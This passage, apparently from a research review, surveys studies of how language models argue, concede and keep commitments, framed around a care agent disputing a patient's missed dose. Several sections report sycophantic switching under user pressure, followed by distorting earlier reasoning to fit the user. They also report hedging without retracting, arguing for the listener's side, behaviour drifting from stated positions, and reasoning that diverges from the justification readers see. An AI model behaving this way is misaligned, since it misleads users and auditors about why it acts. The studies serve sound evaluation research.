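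An auditor cannot identify a reliable judge just by checking whether its scores match its verdicts. The side with more points was the declared winner in 73 per cent of the annotators' judgements and 55 per cent of the models'. Phi-3.5 was the most consistent model, at 71 per cent, but it was also the one that agreed with people no better than chance on three criteria.

### Asking a useful question

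A list of seventeen critical questions helps only if somebody can pick the one that exposes the weak point in an argument. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) collected 220 passages from real debates and nearly 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers marked each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question is useful if its answer could undermine an argument in the passage. For example, if someone says you don't need sunscreen today because they were fine without it yesterday, a useful question is whether today's weather will be the same.

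Eleven models each wrote three questions about each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 57 per cent useful questions, and the weakest model managed 42 per cent. The true figures are probably a little higher, because the automatic scoring gave no credit for questions unlike any in the collection. Half of the questions from the Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker has for a claim. A question like this can be a legal move but pointless, as "What evidence do you have that your medicines are private?" would be.

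Models were much worse at recognising useful questions than at writing them. When the researchers asked models to sort questions into the three categories, no model's agreement with people rose above 0.1. The human annotators' agreement with each other had reached 0.54 after three rounds of work on the guidelines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.57 when it only had to match a new question to one that people had already marked.

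*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same passages. Thirteen teams entered, and the winner scored 67.6 per cent, against 52.9 for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines. Each entry had 102 questions, so one question changes a score by about a percentage point, and small differences between teams mean little. Three of the top four teams gave their models information about argument schemes. Two other teams tried this but dropped it because it helped too little, and one of them found that it made the questions rigid.

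The winners, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, had one model write eight questions and another choose three. GPT-4o did both jobs in the winning entry. In development tests with smaller models, they compared different ways of choosing:

| Who chose the three questions | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.9% |
| A language model (Gemma 2 9B) | 59.3% |
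| A perfect judge | 93.5% |

The eight candidate questions nearly always included three useful ones, but the model that chose among them did little better than chance. This supports letting the patient choose from the candidates herself, although eight questions is a lot to read at bedtime. The test also gives credit only for undermining an argument, so a model that does well on it might still question the patient much harder than it questions itself.

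### Replies to a character attack

Some moves are about the speaker. The patient might say, "You would say that, you work for the company." The agent could rebut this by denying that the company gains anything from the call, undercut it by pointing out that the log is the same whoever pays for the agent, or counterattack by saying, "You've hidden missed doses before."

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, compared how people and models choose among these replies. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character, and had five models write their own replies. Here are the results when the models argued as generic debaters:

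| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT 5.1 | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 70% | 27% | 3% |

Giving the models a candidate's biography and asking them to play that person raised the average share of counterattacks only from 15 to 17 per cent. One human expert and two of the models under test, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, classified the replies. Each model's classifications agreed with the expert's at a kappa of just over 0.6.

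Gajewska and colleagues attribute the shortage of counterattacks to safety training, but they did not test this, for instance by comparing versions of a model with and without it. They treat the shortage as a weakness, which may be right for simulating politicians, but it is desirable in a care agent, which should not answer a patient's suspicion by attacking her character. It matters more here that most of the models tended to treat a character attack as a provocation, and that their counterattacks were often aggressive or abusive. The patient's remark about the company is a fair question about bias, and the agent should answer it.

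The formal model in the same paper would be too crude for her complaint. It accepts an argument only if the argument holds up logically and the speaker is credible. Credibility is either 1 or 0, so one successful attack on the agent's character would defeat everything it had argued, including the log entry. Learning who pays for the agent should make her more cautious about its advice, but she can check the log without trusting the agent.

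### What better models can fix

Nearly all these results come from models that have since been replaced. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) includes GPT-5.2 and finds that GPT models are better than Llama and DeepSeek models at classifying how arguments relate. Nobody seems to have published scores on these tasks for the models released in autumn 2026.

Some of the failures will probably shrink, and may have done so already. Sanayei and colleagues found that the largest Llama model ranked arguments better than the two smaller ones. Giving the models worked examples also more than doubled the link score on Debatepedia, so their scores without examples had understated what they could do. But DeepSeek R1, a much larger model that its developers had trained for step-by-step reasoning, did worse on Debatepedia than all four general-purpose models. It often broke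 the required output format, but fixing that did not close the gap.

Agreement between people roughly indicates how much models can improve. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators largely agreed about the arguments, including whether a speaker had given reasons, so a better model could improve on GPT-4o's 0.30 on that question. Models could also improve well beyond 0.1 at recognising useful critical questions, although people agreed only moderately on those. People disagree so much about who won a debate that a better model would have no reliable answer to match.

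*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that all the models it tested, including the strongest, agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. Some of this gap could be a correctable bias, but people also differ in which arguments they find convincing.

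If the patient's words "And what's she supposed to do about it?" fit three moves equally well, better language understanding will not settle which one she meant. A program can still check whether the ambiguity matters by calculating the result under each plausible label. If the results differ, the agent can ask her, "Do you want to know what she could do, or are you saying she couldn't help?" Five such sentences with three labels each give only 243 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. She may reply that she was just cross. In that case, the record should keep all the plausible labels, and the agent should not ring just because one of them would allow it.

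## Do a language model's commitments and concessions mean what the rules assume?

Suppose the patient argues that her medicines are private, the agent replies, "You're right, I shouldn't tell your daughter," and the program correctly labels this a concession. The rules assume that the agent conceded because of her argument and will stand by the concession until it openly retracts it.

In the medical inquiry game that Shaheen and colleagues describe, an agent can commit only to what is in its initial knowledge base. A language model isn't restricted in this way, and might write "you're right" because the argument was good, because the patient sounded cross, or because people often reply that way.

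A model that concedes a point it doesn't believe breaks no rule, since commitments need not be beliefs. The patient needn't care what the agent believes, as long as it doesn't ring her daughter. But the commitment store is useful to her only if the agent's later words and actions match the commitments in it.

### Nine models under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models stand by their own moral arguments. They took 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer from a collection called MoralChoice, and put nine models through four phases:

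1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it presents to the reader.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the argument scheme that best fits each text, usually from a list of thirteen of Walton's. It then rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once to defend its reasoning and once to defend its justification.
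4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each defence. They assess whether its claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, and whether the model's position stayed stable.

This produced 6,778 scored results, two for each of 3,389 defences. A defence failed if it completely missed the standard for acceptability, relevance or sufficiency at any point. Stability did not count towards failure.

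| Model | Defences that failed | Stability (0 to 1) | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
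| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Only 2.1 per cent of the results had the lowest stability score, which meant that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. The published averages imply that more than a third received the middle score, for hedging or weakening a position, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 75 per cent. Poorly supported defences were about as long as well-supported ones, but contained words such as "might" and "could" about one and a half times as often.

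Hedging is harder for a protocol to handle than reversal. If the agent contradicts itself, a program can find the two conflicting statements in the agent's commitment store. But if the agent gradually weakens "I should tell your daughter" to "it might be worth considering", the program has no contradiction to find, and the patient no longer knows what she is arguing against.

The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people decided the other 352. This agreement is good but less impressive than it looks. Most defences passed, so two judges failing them at random at the overall rate would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time.

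The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested. This probably didn't determine the ranking, since GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, and the two judges almost never disagreed about GPT-5.4's defences. Llama's result is less reliable because Llama often didn't follow the format that separated its reasoning from its answer, so the judges sometimes scored a mixture of the two.

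### Is qualifying a claim a fault?

Suppose the agent says it should tell the daughter, and is then asked the critical question of whether this would harm some other value. The agent answers that it would harm the patient's privacy, so perhaps it should call her only after a second missed dose. The judges would probably treat this as a weakened position, but it may also be what the patient hoped for.

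Henselmans and colleagues cite Walton and Krabbe's view that a dialogue becomes pointless if a party keeps evading commitment or never retracts anything. They think their results look more like evasion, because the models added conditions only after being questioned, usually without retracting anything. But they acknowledge that the scores can't show whether a particular qualification was justified. They searched the defences for phrases of concession such as "on reflection", but 96.7 per cent contained none, so the search didn't settle the matter. The study shows that models soften their claims under questioning, but not that they do so to avoid commitment.

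A protocol could make the difference easier to see. If the agent qualifies its claim, the rules could require it to retract "I should tell your daughter" and claim "I should tell her after a second missed dose". The patient could then challenge the new claim, and an auditor could see when the agent changed its position and after which question. Henselmans and colleagues similarly recommend that the tests include someone affected by the decision who can accept or reject a concession.

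### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

The reasoning and the justification used the same argument scheme in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. The most common scheme, which weighs actions by the values they promote, accounted for about 72 per cent of the reasoning and 67 per cent of the justifications. Arguments from consequences accounted for about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications.

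A care agent might similarly weigh health against privacy in its reasoning, but tell the patient only that she could end up in hospital. She would then argue about the chance of going to hospital, although the agent had made its decision by ranking the two values. Some of the mismatches may come from the judge, a single model that had to pick one scheme for texts that may have contained several.

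The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, typically by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This might be because reasoning lists drawbacks that a polished answer leaves out. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the models could see both texts when defending their reasoning and only the justification when defending that.

GPT-5.4 is missing from these comparisons because OpenAI returns its reasoning in encrypted form, so the researchers could score only its justifications. For Claude and Gemini, they had the companies' summaries of the reasoning, which may not be faithful to the original. An operator who chose GPT-5.4 for its low failure rate would get well-defended justifications, but an outside auditor could not compare them with the reasoning that came before the decision.

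### Giving way to the user

The judges in that study asked questions without taking a side, and models respond differently to someone who takes one, such as a patient who objects.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected pairs of conflicting answers. They then showed each model the rival answer in different ways. In one version, the model saw its own answer and the rival side by side and had to choose the more accurate. In the others, the rival came as a user's reply to the model's answer. The averages were:

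| How the model met the rival answer | Switched when it had been right | Switched when it had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| As a reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a formal reply, giving only the answer | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

All the models except GPT-4o mini switched more often when a user presented the argument than when they compared the same two arguments side by side, though DeepSeek V3's difference was small enough to be chance. More reasoning made the formal replies more persuasive, but a flat assertion with no reasoning worked best. The models may have taken "The answer should be C" as an instruction, or as coming from someone who knew the correct answer. If so, they obeyed without being persuaded, and "concede" would be the wrong label.

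The models seldom apologised for switching. Instead, they distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. This makes auditing harder, because the record would contain a plausible reason for the concession even if that reason didn't cause it. Such concessions also matter in systems such as PERSUASIO, where a participant who concedes the opponent's initial claim ends the dialogue and loses, according to *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*.

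An agent can be right to give way without hearing an argument. If the patient has the right to decide who hears about her medicines, she doesn't need to give reasons for saying "Don't tell my daughter", and the agent should comply and record that it followed an instruction. But if she says "I took that tablet" and the agent disregards the dispenser's log because she sounds certain, it has given up evidence that may matter to her health.

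### Would it have changed its answer anyway?

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, looked for the cause of such changes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Where the copies disagreed, the researchers returned each one to its first answer and asked it the question again under three separate conditions: with no new information, with the other copies' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning.

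The model changed 37 per cent of its answers when it was given no new information. Of the 3,277 answers it kept, it switched 960 to another copy's answer after seeing the other copies' answers alone. It changed another 487 only after also seeing their reasoning. Among the answers it had kept, changes made without seeing any reasoning were therefore about twice as common as changes that required it.

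Some of these changes may still be rational, because disagreement from several others is some evidence of a mistake. When at least one of the others was right, helpful changes were more likely than harmful ones. The rates also varied between models. When asked to reconsider with no new information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent.

Those questions had right answers. On questions of opinion, models can do the reverse and express agreement without changing their position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and in 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. Yet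 in every group, the answer at the end matched the answer at the start in over 90 per cent of comparisons.

Some of the models may have agreed from the start, so they had nothing to change. Strong agreement was also a better sign of a changed answer when it followed an objection. In the two-model debates, when a model strongly agreed with a reply that had leaned towards disagreement, it also switched its answer in 55 to 100 per cent of cases. So "You're right" after the patient has objected is better evidence of a change than general friendliness. But an operator could still fill the record with agreement just by telling the agent to be warm.

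*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Models that had to argue for a false claim conceded in 8.0 per cent of conversations, while those arguing for a true claim conceded in 1 of 1,467. In that setting, a concession was strong evidence that the claim was false. The lack of a concession was only weak evidence that the claim was true, because models kept defending false claims in the other 92 per cent of cases. About a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, so the other party's arguments can't have caused those.

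### Arguing for the listener's side

A model's opening claim may reflect its position no more reliably than its concessions do. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 subjective questions, five times each. They kept the 145 on which each model also gave its usual answer to a reworded version, and treated that answer as the model's prior belief. They consider this a relatively weak measure of belief, but it does show how the model answers when nobody is trying to influence it.

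The models then chose which side to defend before a judge whose description suggested the opposite view. They often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched without a description. A care agent that has read the patient's file might likewise open with the position she seems most likely to accept. The protocol would record that position as the agent's claim, although the agent might have recommended something else to a different patient.

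Each model also argued both sides. Models were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs, and also when they spoke second. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's prior belief as clearer and more relevant. So a well-written argument for telling the daughter is no evidence that the agent would have recommended it without its operator's instructions.

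A simpler explanation for the advantage of arguing for one's own belief may be that the judge often shared that belief. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86 per cent of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, so its own opinions may have influenced those verdicts.

### From words to conduct

A concession does the patient little good if the agent calls her daughter anyway. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared models' stated views after a discussion with their behaviour. They asked for a model's view on moral dilemmas and on requests that raised safety concerns, had it debate another model, and then asked again. To test its behaviour, they also gave it tasks in which its choice of software tool implied taking a side.

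After the debates, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 55 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 41 per cent, compared with 25 and 40 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude's pattern is more troubling for a protocol, because a model whose behaviour changes more often than its stated position may abandon a commitment without retracting it. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the same cases changed in both tests. Some of the changes may also be the kind of instability that Hao and colleagues found when the model received no new information.

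In another test of one-sided persuasion, the two models' stated positions changed early, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An auditor who checked only the first few exchanges could miss the later changes in behaviour.

A model's stated positions can change without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27 per cent of political questions after reading long texts on political topics. A care agent that reads its operator's new policy overnight might treat the patient differently in the morning, but the record of their dialogue would contain no move that explains the change.

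Models also depart from their stated values when they give advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) introduces VALDI, a test built from 4,941 situations in which somebody asks for guidance. The model first labels each of ten values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, by whether its advice should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. It then writes the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. A judge model identifies the values in the advice, and the researchers compare them with the model's labels. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

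| Model | Advice written directly | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. When GPT-4o reasoned about values such as achievement and power, it often left them out of its advice, but it was more likely to keep security. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for safe and socially acceptable answers might explain this, but they didn't test the explanation.

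The scores probably exaggerate the gap. If a model says that its advice should encourage both security and kindness, and then writes a short reply about security, the test counts the missing kindness against it. But a reply can leave out a value without acting against it, and few patients would want all ten values discussed in every reply. The test still shows that an auditor can't predict an agent's advice just by asking it to list its values.

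### What a logged "concede" can show

A logged "concede" shows that the agent publicly accepted a statement, so the patient can hold the agent to it later. But the agent may not have accepted the statement because of her argument, and may not act on it.

An auditor with the same model and settings can investigate why the agent conceded by rerunning the conversation from just before the concession in several ways. The auditor could ask the agent to reconsider, state the patient's objection without a reason, give her full argument, or replace the argument with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the agent concedes in 80 of 100 runs after the full argument and 75 after the bare objection, the argument made little difference. If it concedes in only 10 after the bare objection, the argument probably mattered a lot.

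### Repairs that researchers have tested

Kim and Khashabi suggest presenting a disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. A fresh copy of the agent could compare its argument with the patient's without knowing who wrote which. In their tests, the side-by-side comparison improved accuracy most, but only slightly more than giving the model a full argument as a reply. A new session would also lack the rest of the conversation, which may contain the facts that justified the concession.

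Other researchers have trained models to give way only when they should. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models discuss trivia questions, generated several possible replies at each turn, and trained models to prefer replies that led to more correct answers. Before training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 73 per cent on trivia questions, but only 40 per cent after the user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?" After training, it scored 73 per cent both times.

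Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, compared several versions of this approach on a small Llama model. Over three rounds, they tried to persuade the model of the right answer if its first answer was wrong, and of a wrong answer if its first answer was right.

| Version | Safety: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Knowledge: gave up a right answer |
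|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Told to be cautious and critical | 87% | 81% | 99% | 95% |
| Trained only to resist | 1% | 1% | 14% | 7% |
| Trained to resist and to accept | 70% | 14% | 89% | 74% |

Training only for resistance produced a model that almost never accepted a correction on safety questions. As a care agent, it would keep repeating the claim that the patient missed her dose, even after she had shown it the empty packet. The balanced training worked much better on safety questions, but the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions.

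Both kinds of training need an answer key to separate good persuasion from bad. Such training could help with a dispute about the dispenser's log, but nobody has an answer key for ranking health against privacy. If a company labelled one ranking as correct, the training would teach the agent to resist persuasion from patients who held the other.

Keeping the agent to its earlier concessions is a different problem, and a program outside the model may handle it better. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test in which users added and withdrew instructions during a conversation. A small Llama model followed 89 per cent of the active instructions at the first turn but only 65 per cent at the eighth, and it sometimes followed withdrawn instructions. It did even worse when it had to write out the current list before answering, and its list was right 0.3 per cent of the time. Larger models would presumably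 do better, but it makes sense for ordinary software to maintain the commitment store and show it to the agent at every turn.

The software could also check the agent's replies. Rakshit and colleagues tested a system that compares the values in a draft with those the model had stated, and rewrites the draft if they differ. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577, while correcting only its reasoning raised the score from 0.432 to 0.444. The system identified values with the same method as the final test, which may have inflated the gain. But when people had a preference in blind comparisons, they chose the rewritten reply about two-thirds of the time. For a care agent, this would mean checking each message and phone call against the commitment store before it goes out.

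Promises need their own checks. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent that makes a promise also makes a software call that could carry it out. If the agent says "I'll remind you at eight", the test checks for a call to the reminder tool, but not whether the reminder is set for eight. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes simulated group chats in which the agent has promised something to one person and a message then seems to cancel the promise, sometimes directly and sometimes through somebody else. The care agent would face this problem if it promised the patient not to discuss her tablets and her daughter then wrote, "Mum says it's fine to tell me." The agent would need to ask the patient before replying.

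## Do the rules change who prevails?

Even if the agent keeps every promise in its commitment store, the patient would still want to know whether formal rules make her more or less likely to get her way than an ordinary conversation would. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Experiments with language models show that changing who speaks first, or what the parties may say, can change the result, though in some cases it makes almost no difference.

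### Winning under the rules and seeming to win

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* reports 192 debates on PERSUASIO, which uses a version of Prakken's rules. Models debated each other 144 times, people debated models 36 times, and people debated each other 12 times. The people were 13 computer science students, and the models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had three versions, which debated on its own, as a team of specialised agents that wrote and selected replies, and as a team that could also look up political arguments. In every debate, one side argued from the left and the other from the right about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK.

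The researchers then ranked the debaters in two ways. The formal ranking used the results of the debates. For the ranking of perceived persuasiveness, crowd workers read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements. Both rankings used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Here are some of the 22 debaters:

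| Debater | Rank for perceived persuasiveness | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with look-up | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with look-up | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The formal ranking narrowed the models' lead over the students but did not reverse it. Models took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness, while a student placed first in the formal ranking. The paper's text counts six students in the formal top ten, but its table shows five. Either number is close to what chance would produce, since 13 of the 22 debaters were students. Students also filled the bottom eight places, so the average formal rank was 8 for the models and 14 for the students.

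These results are also shaky. Going by the totals, the average student took part in fewer than five debates, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. Mistral Medium on its own came second without debating a person.

A debater can formally win on PERSUASIO with worse arguments by holding out longer than the opponent. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own, and the debate is a draw if neither side does so within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part. The models' instructions also described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which gave the models a reason to avoid both.

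Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted its claim, so a model that was slow to recognise its own defeat would have done better. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing the results with a neutral judge's. For the students, GPT-4o labelled the moves and updated the commitments, although it was also one of the debaters. In a test on 60 sentences, the three candidate models had F1 scores of only about 0.6 out of 1 for labelling moves, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. It often confused "why" moves with "question" moves, which wouldn't end a debate, but mislabelling a student's polite remark as a concession could.

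The rankings may differ partly because the crowd saw four-turn excerpts, which can leave out the exchange that decided the debate. Because every debate used the same rules, the study can't show whether those rules changed who won. It does show that an auditor shouldn't pick the winner of the missed-dose dispute by reading a few turns and deciding who sounds better, since the agent would probably sound better even if it had lost.

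### Who speaks first

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026) changed a debate rule. They took 1,000 contested dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, for example that the writer was to blame or that nobody was.

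In the parallel version, the models answered at the same time and saw each other's verdicts only after the round ended. In the turn-taking version, each model saw the verdicts already given in that round. Including additional tests on other models, the researchers ran more than 30,000 debates.

In the parallel debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 per cent of dilemmas when debating Claude and 0.6 per cent when debating Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 often adopted the other model's verdict. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude went first, but the two agreed only 40 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 went first.

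Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two tendencies. One is repeating one's own previous verdict, and the other is copying a verdict that somebody has just given. The table shows how much each multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict:

| Model | It gave this verdict in the previous round | One earlier speaker gave this verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
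| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. With a ratio of 9.20, a verdict that GPT-4.1 would otherwise give 30 per cent of the time is given about 80 per cent of the time after a single earlier speaker has given it. GPT-4.1 therefore tended to keep its own verdict once it had given one, but to follow somebody else's if it hadn't. This may be why it seemed so resistant to changing its verdict in parallel debates, where it always gave one before receiving anyone else's.

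The speaking order could also affect the final verdict. On its own, GPT-4.1 usually decided that the writer was not at fault. In debates between all three models, over 70 per cent of dilemmas ended with that verdict when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The models' reasons converged more when they reached agreement. Another model identified up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In parallel debates that started with disagreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60 per cent when they reached consensus and by 6 to 17 per cent when they did not. The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or one may have adopted the other's wording along with its verdict.

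Instructions changed these habits only partly. When told to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't reach agreement more often, and GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible in parallel debates. Not every model follows the first speaker. DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to keep its own verdicts about as strongly as GPT-4.1 did, but its odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved when an earlier speaker had chosen it.

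No people took part in these debates, so they don't show how a patient and a care agent would affect each other. A patient might find it hard to contradict an agent that speaks first, or she might hold her position more firmly. The agent might also respond to her differently than it would to another model, although the tests of user pressure suggest that it would often give way to her too. The verdicts had no consequences. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested only the order of speaking, without typed moves or commitment stores.

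The results give a designer good reason to record the agent's recommendation before the agent reads the patient's. Both could write down an opening position, and the program could then reveal them at the same time. If the agent later came to agree with her, an auditor would at least know that it had started from a different position. This requires one extra message and might make the agent harder to persuade, as it did with GPT-4.1, so the designer would need to test the model with and without this step.

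### The value a model already favours

A model's own leanings can decide a dispute regardless of speaking order. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) set up conversations in which an assistant and a user pushed for the same value or for opposing ones. They used two trade-offs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. One is between self-direction and security, which is close to the patient's dispute about privacy and health. The other is between power and universalism, or concern for everybody's interests.

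The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and another model played the user. The researchers wrote ten scenarios and compared seven conditions, ranging from no steering to steering the assistant and user in opposite directions. Two of the four methods for steering the assistant used written instructions, one with reminders when it drifted and one without. The other two directly altered the model's activations, the numbers inside it that represent the conversation. The researchers ran each of the 570 resulting configurations five times, for ten turns each time.

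To measure the results, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly it is expressing each value. For opposing values a and b, the score at turn t is

Aₜ = zₜᵃ − zₜᵇ

where each z is the probe's estimate for that value, adjusted so that different values are comparable. A positive average over the ten turns means that value a prevailed. Without any steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power, so the researchers made these value a.

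When the assistant and the user supported opposing values, the value that the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Neither role won consistently. If the same happened with a care agent, the model's preference for independence would help a patient who argued for her own, even if the operator had told the agent to put safety first. The same preference would hinder a patient who wanted her daughter to watch over her when the operator wanted the agent to stress independence.

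The averages don't show how much the scores changed from turn to turn. In one condition, Qwen had written instructions to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Its average score started at 2.10, but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed in that range. Testing only the first reply would have greatly overstated how well the instructions worked. The effect of altering the activations often lasted better over ten turns, but in some directions it made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space.

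"Prevailed" here means only that, by the probe's scores, the model was expressing one value more strongly than the other. The scores don't show whether it would have rung the daughter. The probe is moderately accurate, and the researchers did not check its scores against people's judgements of the conversations. The assistants were fairly small models, and the simulated user may have pushed harder or more consistently than a real person would.

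The conversations had no formal rules either, so the study doesn't show whether a protocol would have weakened the models' leanings. Because of those leanings, researchers testing a new protocol would need to have the agent argue both sides. If it argued only for privacy and did well, they couldn't tell whether the rules had helped it or the model already favoured that side.

### When the AI is the mediator

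The best evidence on deliberation comes from experiments where people disagree with each other and the AI only mediates. The best-known system is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 participants. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political question. One language model then drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

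Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a fairly small margin. More importantly, the groups' disagreement fell after mediated discussion, but not after discussion without a mediator.

The round of criticism also affected whose views counted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. This could be a fault, or a fair response to people who had explained why a statement was unacceptable to them. Either way, a designer who adds a round of objections may be changing who has influence, even if the purpose is only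 to improve the wording.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with participants' freedom to reason together, which is the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Volpe's objection also applies to a care agent whose developers reward it for ending conversations in agreement.

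Later experiments have tested AI mediators in live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real money among charities. In the larger of their two studies, each of 225 groups held three five-minute discussions in random order: one with no facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as hasty agreement and asked questions about them.

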